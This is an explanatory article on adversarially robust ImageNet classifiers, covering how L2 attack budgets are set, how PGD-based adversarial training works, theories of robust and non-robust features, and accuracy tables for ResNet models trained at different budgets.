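# Adversarially robust ImageNet models and how the L2 attack budget changes their internal representations

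## What an L2 budget is and how a robust ImageNet model is trained

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "pig" or "airliner". Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 for validation. If a classifier is trained in the usual way, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can switch its label. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by training the network on images that an attack has deliberately perturbed. The L2 budget, written ε and chosen before training, is one common way to limit the size of these perturbations. Networks trained at different budgets differ in accuracy, in robustness, and in what their inner layers respond to. The last difference is why people with no particular interest in computer security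 now study them.

The network in most of these experiments is ResNet-50, a convolutional network about fifty layers deep. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer works on pixels, and each later layer works on the output of the layers before it. ResNet-50 condenses the image into 2,048 numbers, its next-to-last set of activations, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) follow the usual convention and call these 2,048 numbers the representation of the image. The linear classifier can only weight and add them, so any difference it uses to tell two breeds of dog apart must already be present in the representation.

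Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores match the correct label poorly. A standard model trains only on unperturbed images, which corresponds to ε = 0.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would make a network assign a label they chose. On ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet, a leading network of the time, and got it to label various ordinary photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is an L2 length of roughly 2.5.

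Random noise is much less harmful than targeted changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the images with targeted changes also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which suggested that the cause was not specific to one training run.

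Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why small changes suffice. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, then a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. When each component of δ has the same sign as the matching weight, the contributions add up, so with enough inputs the total is large even though every component is tiny. The same reasoning applies to an L2 budget of ε, where the largest possible change in the score is ε times the L2 length of w and occurs when δ points along w. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes the score by that amount divided by the square root of the number of inputs, which is nearly 400 times less for a 224 × 224 colour image.

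This is also why training on noisy images is a poor defence. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, and two networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

### The objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses. With an L2 budget it reads:

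```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of   [ max  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
```

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The perturbation δ has one entry for every value in the image, and ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues trained with L∞ budgets, which limit how much each value can change, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. They used L2 attacks only for testing.

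Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent approximates it. For an L2 budget, one round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images. Start δ at zero, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did, or at a small random value, as Engstrom and colleagues did.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of x + δ. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
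3. Rescale the gradient to a fixed length, the step size, and add it to δ.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection: it returns δ to the nearest point of the ball of radius ε around the image. Implementations usually also clip the perturbed image so that every value stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
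6. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss. Then discard δ. The next time the image comes up the weights have changed, and the attack starts afresh.

Engstrom and colleagues used seven attack steps of length 0.5 at ε = 3. The Salman models are a public family of ImageNet networks trained at ε = 0 and at nine L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which used three steps of length 2ε/3. In both recipes the step lengths add up to more than ε, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and then move along it. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a three-step attack takes about four times as much computation as standard training.

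Step 6 ignores that different weights would have led to a different δ. The justification is Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Deep networks do not meet those conditions, partly because their functions have kinks and partly because the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. They also tested how much the attack's result depends on its starting point by restarting it from 100,000 random points for several images. The final losses clustered tightly, even though the attack ended in many different places. The same kind of search is therefore unlikely to find a much more damaging perturbation, but one could still exist, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit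 on the true value.

Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at ε = 3, both on full ImageNet. The standard network classified 76.13% of unperturbed test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 0.13% after an attack with a test budget of 3. The robust network scored 57.90% and 35.16%. Its robustness was only partial, since the attack still overturned about four in ten of its correct answers. Accuracy was much higher on Restricted ImageNet, a subset that groups some of the classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. A robust network with the same architecture and budget scored 92.39% on unperturbed images from this subset and 81.91% under attack. Many early experiments used Restricted ImageNet because training robust networks on the full dataset was difficult and required a lot of computation.

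### How large the budgets are

A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, a number whose square root is about 388. If a perturbation of length ε changes every value by the same amount, each value moves by ε/388. Multiplying by 255 converts this to the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

| L2 budget ε | Change per value if spread evenly (grey levels out of 255) | The same budget spent on as few values as possible |
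|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | one value moves by about 2.5 grey levels |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | one value moves by half its range |
| 1 | 0.66 | one value goes from 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | nine values go from 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 25 values go from 0 to 1 |

Nine values make up three pixels, so an attack with ε = 3 can either make a faint change of two grey levels everywhere or turn three black pixels white. Real attacks fall between these extremes, because the gradient step puts most of the change where the loss is most sensitive. At ε = 0.01, rounding would remove an evenly spread perturbation if the image were saved as a normal 8-bit file, but the perturbation remains in training because the network receives unrounded numbers.

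An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately. A limit of 4/255, another common choice for ImageNet, allows every value to change by four grey levels at once, which produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, more than twice ε = 3. But a large change to a few pixels can fit within the smaller L2 budget and still exceed the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, and no conversion factor turns an L2 result into an L∞ result.

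The effect of a budget also depends on image size, so ε values cannot be compared directly across datasets. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the usual budget there, ε = 0.5, allows every value to change by 2.3 grey levels. By that measure, it is slightly larger than ε = 3 on ImageNet and seven times as large as ε = 0.5 on ImageNet.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues gave the standard account of how the budget affects which patterns a network can use. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an adversary adds a perturbation δ to each image, within the budget,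 to make y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. If the adversary can push the average below zero, the feature is useful but non-robust, and it tends to have the wrong sign on attacked images. The same feature can be robust at a budget of ε = 0.5 and non-robust at ε = 3.

Standard training does not make this distinction, because any useful feature lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise for this reason. To test the idea, they picked a wrong target class for every image in an ordinary training set. They then used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to perturb each image until a standard network assigned it to the target class, keeping within an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. They stored each perturbed image under its target label, so the resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for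 example. They trained new networks on this dataset from scratch and tested them on normal, correctly labelled images.

The new networks classified many of them correctly. With target classes drawn at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3% and 96.6%. The new networks must have learned mostly from the perturbations, since little else in the images correlated with the labels.

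A small loophole remains, because a perturbation can also carry a trace of robust features from the target class. Ilyas and colleagues mostly closed it with a harsher test, in which they shifted every label by one class, so that all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. Visible content then predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would fail on normal images. Accuracy on normal images was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for Restricted ImageNet. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones, as expected if that network makes little use of non-robust features.

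Standard networks therefore learn useful non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that such features account for all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the relabelling results, then looked for attacks that do not rely on these features. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A perturbation that also shifts the outputs of the other four has probably altered a real feature of the data. They call a perturbation that fools only the attacked network an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot in that network's particular weights. Weak attacks on standard networks produced a sizeable share of bugs, while stronger attacks mostly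 manipulated features. Adversarial training protected against both bugs and feature manipulation.

Their experiments used L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so the proportions may not hold for L2 budgets on ImageNet. The distinction still matters there, because a network that resists attack better than another may have learned different features or just have fewer blind spots, and robust accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases. Finding out what changed inside the network requires examining its representation directly.

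Non-robust features do not always help on normal images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a standard ResNet-50 and a Salman model trained at ε = 1 on all 50,000 unattacked ImageNet validation images. On 10.00% of the images, only the standard network was right, and on 4.28%, only the robust network was right. They attribute the standard network's errors in the smaller group to non-robust patterns that point to the wrong class. Some of these errors must reflect ordinary disagreement, since any two separately trained networks differ on some images, but removing the finest detail from these images was enough for the standard network to get nearly a third of them right.

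## Theory: which features survive a given budget

The larger the budget, the fewer patterns a network can rely on under attack. Several theories try to predict which patterns disappear, and whether they do so gradually or at a threshold. These theories range from a short approximation that applies to almost any network when the budget is small, to full proofs about two-layer networks trained on artificial data.

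### Small budgets penalise the input gradient

Let L(x) be the loss on an image x with its correct label, and let ∇L(x) be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost linearly:

```
L(x + δ)  ≈  L(x) + δ·∇L(x)
```

The attack looks for the δ that makes the last term as large as possible. Among all perturbations of length ε, the best one points along the gradient, and it adds ε‖∇L(x)‖₂ to the loss. Putting this into the adversarial training objective gives:

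```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of   [ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₂ ]
```

Adversarial training with a small budget is therefore roughly standard training plus a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input, and ε sets the size of the penalty. A faint pattern needs large weights to influence the score, and large weights produce large gradients, so as ε increases, the penalty discourages the use of faint patterns first.

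*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the result for a general family of budgets. With an L∞ budget, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient instead of its Euclidean length. The penalty in this paper has a weight of ε/2 because the loss is averaged over clean and attacked images. The paper also proves that in most standard architectures, before training, the damage from an attack with a fixed size per pixel grows with the square root of the number of pixels. In its experiments, this growth persisted after training, but stronger regularisation weakened it. Gradients were also much smaller on training images than on test images, so a penalty that works on the training set may protect new images less well.

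The approximation gets worse as ε grows. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, write ω(ε) for the most that the loss can exceed the straight-line estimate within a distance of ε. For a smooth loss, ω(ε) is proportional to ε², so doubling the budget doubles the penalty but quadruples this possible error. They showed that no perturbation within the budget can change a correct answer if

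```
ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)  ≥  ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂
```

where ℓ is a loss that measures how close the image is to being misclassified and ℓ₀ is the value at which the answer changes. A small gradient is not enough, because ω(ε) may be large. This is a particular risk in networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the loss can be nearly level at an image and rise steeply a short distance away.

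Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested how far the penalty can replace adversarial training on full ImageNet. They used a Swin Transformer, which has smooth activations, and an L∞ budget of 4/255. The network trained with the penalty, without any attacked images, scored 51.58% under attack at 4/255, against 56.12% for adversarial training. The gap was only 1.18 points at a test budget of 2/255 and 0.42 points at 1/255, as expected from a first-order approximation. However, the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller test budgets if it had been trained at those budgets.

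Training an ordinary ResNet-50 with the penalty made clean accuracy collapse and barely raised robust accuracy. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU activations with a smooth alternative, the penalty and adversarial training gave very similar results. The Salman ResNet-50s use ReLU, so the penalty may describe them less well than it describes a Swin Transformer. It could still describe them well despite failing as a training method, because an attack with several steps can find the steep regions near an image, and training on those attacks may flatten those regions.

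### Linear classifiers: an exact answer at every budget

For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation becomes exact. Let the label y be −1 or +1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The margin y·w·x is positive when the answer is correct. Since an attack can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₂, the worst perturbation δ leaves a margin of

```
y·w·(x + δ)  =  y·w·x − ε‖w‖₂
```

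Dividing by ‖w‖₂ expresses the same condition geometrically. An image is safe if it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and more than ε away from it.

The formula also provides a check on the gradient penalty. For a classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1, an image with a margin of 2, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the clean loss is 0.127. At ε = 0.5, the penalty formula predicts a loss of 0.187 under attack, and the true value is 0.201. At ε = 3, it predicts 0.485, but the true value is 1.313 because the attack has pushed the image across the boundary, where the loss rises faster.

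An L2 budget does not always change what a linear classifier learns. If a boundary can separate the classes completely, subtracting the same ε from every image's distance to the boundary does not change which boundary is furthest from its nearest images. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) cites a similar earlier proof that L2 adversarial training and standard training converge to the same direction for two Gaussian classes. The budget matters only when accurate features conflict with features that are hard to disturb.

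### Many weak features against one strong feature

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) designed a dataset in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each example has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with it. Their theorems use an L∞ budget, but the same idea works with an L2 budget.

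Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.02y and variance 1. A single feature has the correct sign only 50.8% of the time. A linear classifier that gives every feature a weight of 0.01 has a weight vector of length 1, and its score has mean 2y and variance 1. The score therefore has the correct sign with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

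An attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε, so accuracy becomes Φ(2 − ε), which is 84.1% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. At ε = 2, the attack shifts each weak feature by only 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation, but this removes the entire difference between the classes.

The strong feature equals 5y in 90% of examples and −5y in the rest. An attack must move it by 5 to change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 90% accuracy at every budget below 5. A learner choosing between the two options should switch to the strong feature at about ε = 0.72, where Φ(2 − ε) drops to 90%.

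A learner that can combine them has no reason to switch so abruptly. Give the combined weak score a weight of 1 and the strong feature a weight of t. The attack then lowers the margin by ε√(1 + t²), and the best value of t changes with the budget:

| Budget ε | Weak features only, under attack | Strong feature only, under attack | Best mixture, under attack | Best t | Clean accuracy of that mixture |
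|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 90% | 98.8% | 0.11 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 90% | 96.6% | 0.15 | 98.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 90% | 92.8% | 0.22 | 98.1% |
| 1.3 | 75.8% | 90% | 90.5% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 90% | 90.0% | 0.8 or more | about 90% |

At ε = 1, the relative weight of the strong feature has doubled, but clean accuracy has fallen by less than one point because the weak features still correct most of the strong feature's mistakes. By ε = 2, the weak features can no longer do this under attack, and the learner gains nothing by using them. The budget can therefore change which features a classifier relies on well before its clean accuracy drops much.

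Vulnerability also depends on whether the budget is L∞ or L2. An L∞ attack lowers the margin by its per-input limit times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 100 for the combined weak score and 1 for the strong feature, so an L∞ attack is especially effective against evidence spread over many inputs. Under an L2 budget, spreading the evidence makes no difference, and the combined weak score is exactly as vulnerable as a single feature with mean 2y and variance 1, because their weight vectors have the same length.

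### When robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on robust accuracy that applies to every classifier on their dataset. Let p be the probability that the strong feature is right, and let the L∞ attack be large enough to move each weak feature by twice its mean. Then a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − a has robust accuracy of at most a·p/(1 − p). For example, if p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have robust accuracy of at most 19%.

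In the proof, the attack shifts the weak features until they follow exactly the distribution of the opposite class. An attacked example with y = +1 whose strong feature is correct then looks the same as an unattacked example with y = −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with very high clean accuracy must rely on the weak features in such cases, so it misclassifies the attacked example as −1. The same argument holds for a large enough L2 attack. In the numerical example, the attack needs a length of 4, which moves each of the 10,000 weak features by 0.04.

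This trade-off comes from the way the dataset is built, since no classifier for it can be both very accurate and robust. The same may not be true of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of two classes that can be separated by a perfectly accurate and robust boundary. Standard training produces an accurate but fragile boundary instead, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples of MNIST with an L2 budget, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. As they added data, this advantage disappeared and the standard model became the more accurate of the two.

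### Gaussian classes and the direction of the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a case where the effect of an L2 budget is gradual and has a formula. The two classes are Gaussian distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies an image x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the points vary little, because a small difference between the classes is informative there. These directions are also the easiest to attack, since a short perturbation along them can move a point by many standard deviations.

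When an adversary perturbs the training points, the learned mean stays the same but the learned covariance changes to

```
Σ_robust  =  ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in every direction, and λ falls as the budget ε rises. At ε = 0 the terms with 1/λ vanish and the formula returns Σ. As the budget grows, the learned spread moves towards I. This overestimates the noise in directions with little variation, so the classifier relies on them less.

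Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. At a budget of about 0.06, λ is 100 and the learned variances are 1.02 and 0.026, so the larger variance barely changes while the smaller more than doubles. If the class means differ equally in both directions, the low-variance direction has 100 times the weight of the other before adversarial training and about 39 times afterwards.

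The change also affects the gradient of the classifier's score, which points along Σ⁻¹μ. This gradient lies along the line between the two class means if the learned variances are all equal, but can point far from it otherwise. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that line can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ). In the example, the largest possible angle falls from about 79° to 72°. Ilyas and colleagues suggested this as a reason why the gradients of robust networks look more like recognisable objects. The theorem covers only the worst case over possible class means, so it does not guarantee an improvement for every pair of classes.

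The covariance formula holds only for budgets below a threshold that depends on the data, and for a slightly simplified adversary. This adversary applies the same linear rule to every point and stays within the budget on average, though its perturbations all approach length ε as the number of dimensions grows. More importantly, the classifier has no hidden layers and can only reweight its input directions, so the theory cannot show whether adversarial training produces new features or adjusts the ones a standard network already has.

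### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li study which features survive a given budget in a two-layer ReLU network trained on artificial data with two classes. Each input combines about k directions from a fixed set of d perpendicular directions, plus noise, with k smaller than √d. The label depends on a weighted sum of the directions present in the input.

After standard training, many hidden neurons have weights of roughly this form:

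```
weights  ≈  one dictionary direction  +  (k/d) × a weighted sum of all the others
```

The first part is a useful, robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. Each direction contributes very little to the mixture, and a normal input contains so few active directions that the mixture hardly responds. An attacker can add a small amount of every direction at once, which produces a response about √d times larger than that to a normal input of the same length as the perturbation.

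Standard training builds up these mixtures because gradient descent makes small local improvements. The weighted sum of all directions correlates with the label, so every training step adds a little of it to the neurons. Training on normal images does almost nothing to remove it later, even with more data or longer training. The vulnerable direction depends on the data, not on the random starting weights, which would explain why the same perturbation often fools separately trained networks.

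Adversarial training removes the dense mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that it can do this while changing the network's weights by only a vanishing fraction of their total size, and that the network then resists almost every L2 attack up to a length slightly below 1/√k. A linear classifier on the same data fails at around 1/√d. Ignoring constant factors, these lengths are 0.19 and 0.01 when k = 28 and d = 10,000, for inputs with a signal of length about 1. The network does better because a ReLU neuron with a suitable threshold outputs zero for small inputs, so it filters out a perturbation spread thinly over thousands of directions, whereas a linear classifier adds up all the pieces.

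On this account, a robust network mostly has cleaner versions of the features a standard network already learned. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-10 by training standard networks further on L2 attacks and comparing each neuron's weights before and after. For most neurons, they expected a correlation of around 0.8 or more with the same neuron's earlier weights and 0.2 or less with other neurons' weights. AlexNet and ResNet-34 broadly followed this pattern. ResNet-34 went from above 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy to above 65% clean and 42% robust accuracy.

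That experiment was biased towards small changes because the second stage of training started from the weights of the first. The theorem assumes the same starting point. In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect that such a network would not learn the mixtures in the first place. Comparing weights neuron by neuron cannot confirm this, because two separately trained networks may store the same features in different neurons.

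### Competition between features during training

Li and Li reach a different conclusion with different artificial data. In each image, a few patches contain a strong robust feature of the correct class, like a cat's ears, and many others contain a weak non-robust feature of the same class, like a faint texture. A two-layer convolutional network learns both features, and the proof tracks how quickly it learns each one.

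Let A be the network's weight on the robust feature and B its weight on the non-robust one. Early in standard training, the growth of each weight is proportional to:

```
robust feature:       A² × (sum of strength³ over the robust patches)
non-robust feature:   B² × (sum of strength³ over the non-robust patches)
```

The proof assumes that the non-robust sum is much larger, because there are so many weak patches. A weight also grows faster as it gets larger, so B outgrows A and soon classifies the training images correctly. The loss is then close to zero, so A stops growing before it becomes important. The network ends up accurate but easy to attack, even though a robust solution with equally low loss exists.

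Adversarial training begins the same way. At first the weights are so small that the attack has little effect, and B grows faster. Once B is large, the attack can cancel the non-robust feature completely, because the budget is at least as large as that feature's strength, and B stops growing. The attack can remove only part of the robust feature, so A keeps growing and eventually dominates.

Li and Li simulated this with one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, for which the two sums are 8 and 15. With an L∞ budget of 1.2, robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 rounds of training, then rose as the network learned the robust feature. They also tracked real networks as they trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, again with L∞ budgets. Standard training mostly produced non-robust features, and adversarial training shifted the balance towards robust ones. But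 they defined robust features as whatever an adversarially trained network responds to, so part of this result may arise only because adversarially trained networks resemble one another.

The proof covers single-step attacks with L∞ budgets about as large as the weak features. Li and Li say that it extends easily to L2. The proof does not compare different budgets. If real images contain features of many strengths, a natural extension is that each feature drops out when the budget reaches its strength, but Li and Li did not prove this.

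### What this predicts for ImageNet networks

The theories make different predictions about a family of deep networks trained at increasing L2 budgets:

| Theory | Expected change as ε grows | Assumption least likely to hold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Input gradients shrink steadily | The loss is almost linear within the budget |
| Weak and strong features | Reliance moves gradually to features that separate the classes by a large distance | The features are fixed in advance |
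| Gaussian classes | Directions with little variation lose weight, and gradients turn towards the difference between classes | Each class is a single cloud of points, and the budget is small |
| Feature purification | Faint mixtures disappear, and the main features stay | Images are sparse combinations of perpendicular directions |
| Competition during training | Weak features stall once the budget matches their strength, and strong ones replace them | Features come in just two strengths |

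The predictions in the last two rows differ most clearly. A standard network and a robust one should share most of their main features if purification is right, but if competition is right, the standard network may never have learned some of the features that the robust one depends on. Both could be partly true of a real network, which might lose faint mixtures at small budgets and whole features at larger ones. A small experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) supports the loss of whole features. Adversarial training with L2 attacks discarded exactly the 70 features out of 100 that Elimadi had made weak, although the network was trained to reconstruct its input, not classify it.

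None of the theories predicts whether a particular pattern in photographs will drop out at ε = 0.5 or at ε = 3, because they take the pattern's strength in pixel units as given. The proofs about training also cover only networks with at most two layers. A network with fifty layers can combine faint edges into a shape detector that is much harder to disturb than any single edge, so the strength of a feature depends partly on what the network has learned.

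The number of classes also matters. Three of the five theories assume two classes, and even Li and Li, who allow many, give each class its own perpendicular features. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog alone, and many share an overall shape and differ only in details of the coat or face. If these details are weak in L2 terms, a larger budget should blur the distinctions between breeds long before it affects the distinction between dogs and birds. Engstrom and colleagues' results at ε = 3 are consistent with this, since robust training gave much higher accuracy on nine broad classes than on the full 1,000.

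## The same networks trained at ten budgets: accuracy and robustness

Testing these theories on ImageNet requires networks that differ as little as possible except in their training budget. The Salman models come closest to this. Salman and colleagues trained them to test whether robust networks make better starting points for other image tasks. They also released the weights, which other researchers now use to study how the budget changes a network's internal representations.

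The family covers four architectures, each trained at ε = 0 and at all nine L2 budgets. ResNet-18 is a shallower relative of ResNet-50. WideResNet-50-2 and WideResNet-50-4 are ResNet-50s with two and four times as many filters per layer. The extra filters are inside the network's blocks, so all three versions of ResNet-50 still represent an image with 2,048 numbers, while ResNet-18 uses 512.

Every network started from random weights and trained on full ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). The batch size was 512, and the learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. These settings were the same at every budget, but the size of the attack's three steps grew in proportion to ε. Salman and colleagues also trained six other architectures at ε = 0 and ε = 3 only, and three of the four main ones at L∞ budgets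 from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

### Clean accuracy falls steadily

The table gives the percentage of unperturbed ImageNet validation images that each network classified correctly.

| Training budget ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | WideResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
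| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |
| Points lost from 0 to 5 | 24.2 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 12.7 |

Up to ε = 0.05, the budget makes little difference to accuracy. WideResNet-50-2 is 0.2 to 0.3 points more accurate at these budgets than at ε = 0, but that may be chance. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error of each figure is about 0.2 points, and a second training run would also change the figures.

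From ε = 0.1 onwards, every increase in the budget lowers the accuracy of all four networks. ResNet-50 loses 5.4 points between ε = 0 and ε = 1, then 3.8 points per unit of ε up to 3, and 3.4 per unit from there to 5. The decline seems to speed up after ε = 1 in the table only because the budgets are unevenly spaced. If most useful features had about the same strength, accuracy should drop sharply when the budget reached that strength. A steady decline fits better with features of many different strengths.

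### Wider networks lose less

Standard ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-4 differ by 8.1 points in clean accuracy, and the gap grows to 19.6 points when both are trained at ε = 5. A WideResNet-50-4 trained at ε = 3 is about as accurate on clean images as a standard ResNet-18 (69.67% against 69.79%). Clean accuracy is therefore little help in inferring a network's training budget unless the architecture is also known.

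These results suggest that robustness uses up capacity, meaning the range of functions a network can learn. A robust network has to give the right answer throughout a ball around each training image, whereas a standard network only has to give it at the image itself. This can require a more complicated decision boundary. A small network may be able to fit the images but not the balls around them, and then it loses accuracy on the classes that are hardest to separate.

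The six other architectures show that capacity in this sense depends on more than the number of weights. DenseNet-161 has about 29 million weights, and its accuracy falls from 77.37% at ε = 0 to 66.12% at ε = 3. VGG16 has about 138 million, most of them in its final layers, but its accuracy falls further, from 73.66% to 56.78%. ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, loses the most, at 21.4 points.

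Extra capacity also needs enough data to be useful. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used an L∞ budget of 4/255 to train vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. On ImageNet alone, moving from their large model to a huge one raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. When they added ImageNet-21K, with about 13 million images, and trained for longer, the same change raised it by 2.2 points.

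### Accuracy under attack

The accuracy tables for the Salman models cover only clean images. MadryLab's *robustness* software library, from an overlapping group of researchers, includes the two ResNet-50s that Engstrom and colleagues compared, one standard and one trained at ε = 3. It lists their ImageNet accuracy at several L2 test budgets. The figures below are accuracy percentages after a 100-step attack.

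| Test budget ε | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.13 | 57.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 54.42 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 50.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 43.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 35.09 |

A test budget of 0.5 reduces the standard network's accuracy to 3%, while the robust network loses only 3.5 points. The robust network's accuracy then declines almost linearly, by 7 to 8 points per unit of ε, and this trend doesn't change as the test budget approaches 3.

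These ImageNet tests stop at the training budget. MadryLab tested further on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50s trained at four L2 budgets:

| Test budget ε (CIFAR-10) | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 92.77 | 90.83 | 81.62 |
| 0.25 | 7.34 | 81.19 | 82.31 | 75.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 62.13 | 70.11 | 68.61 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 20.66 | 40.22 | 52.61 |
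| 2 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 4.97 | 18.05 |

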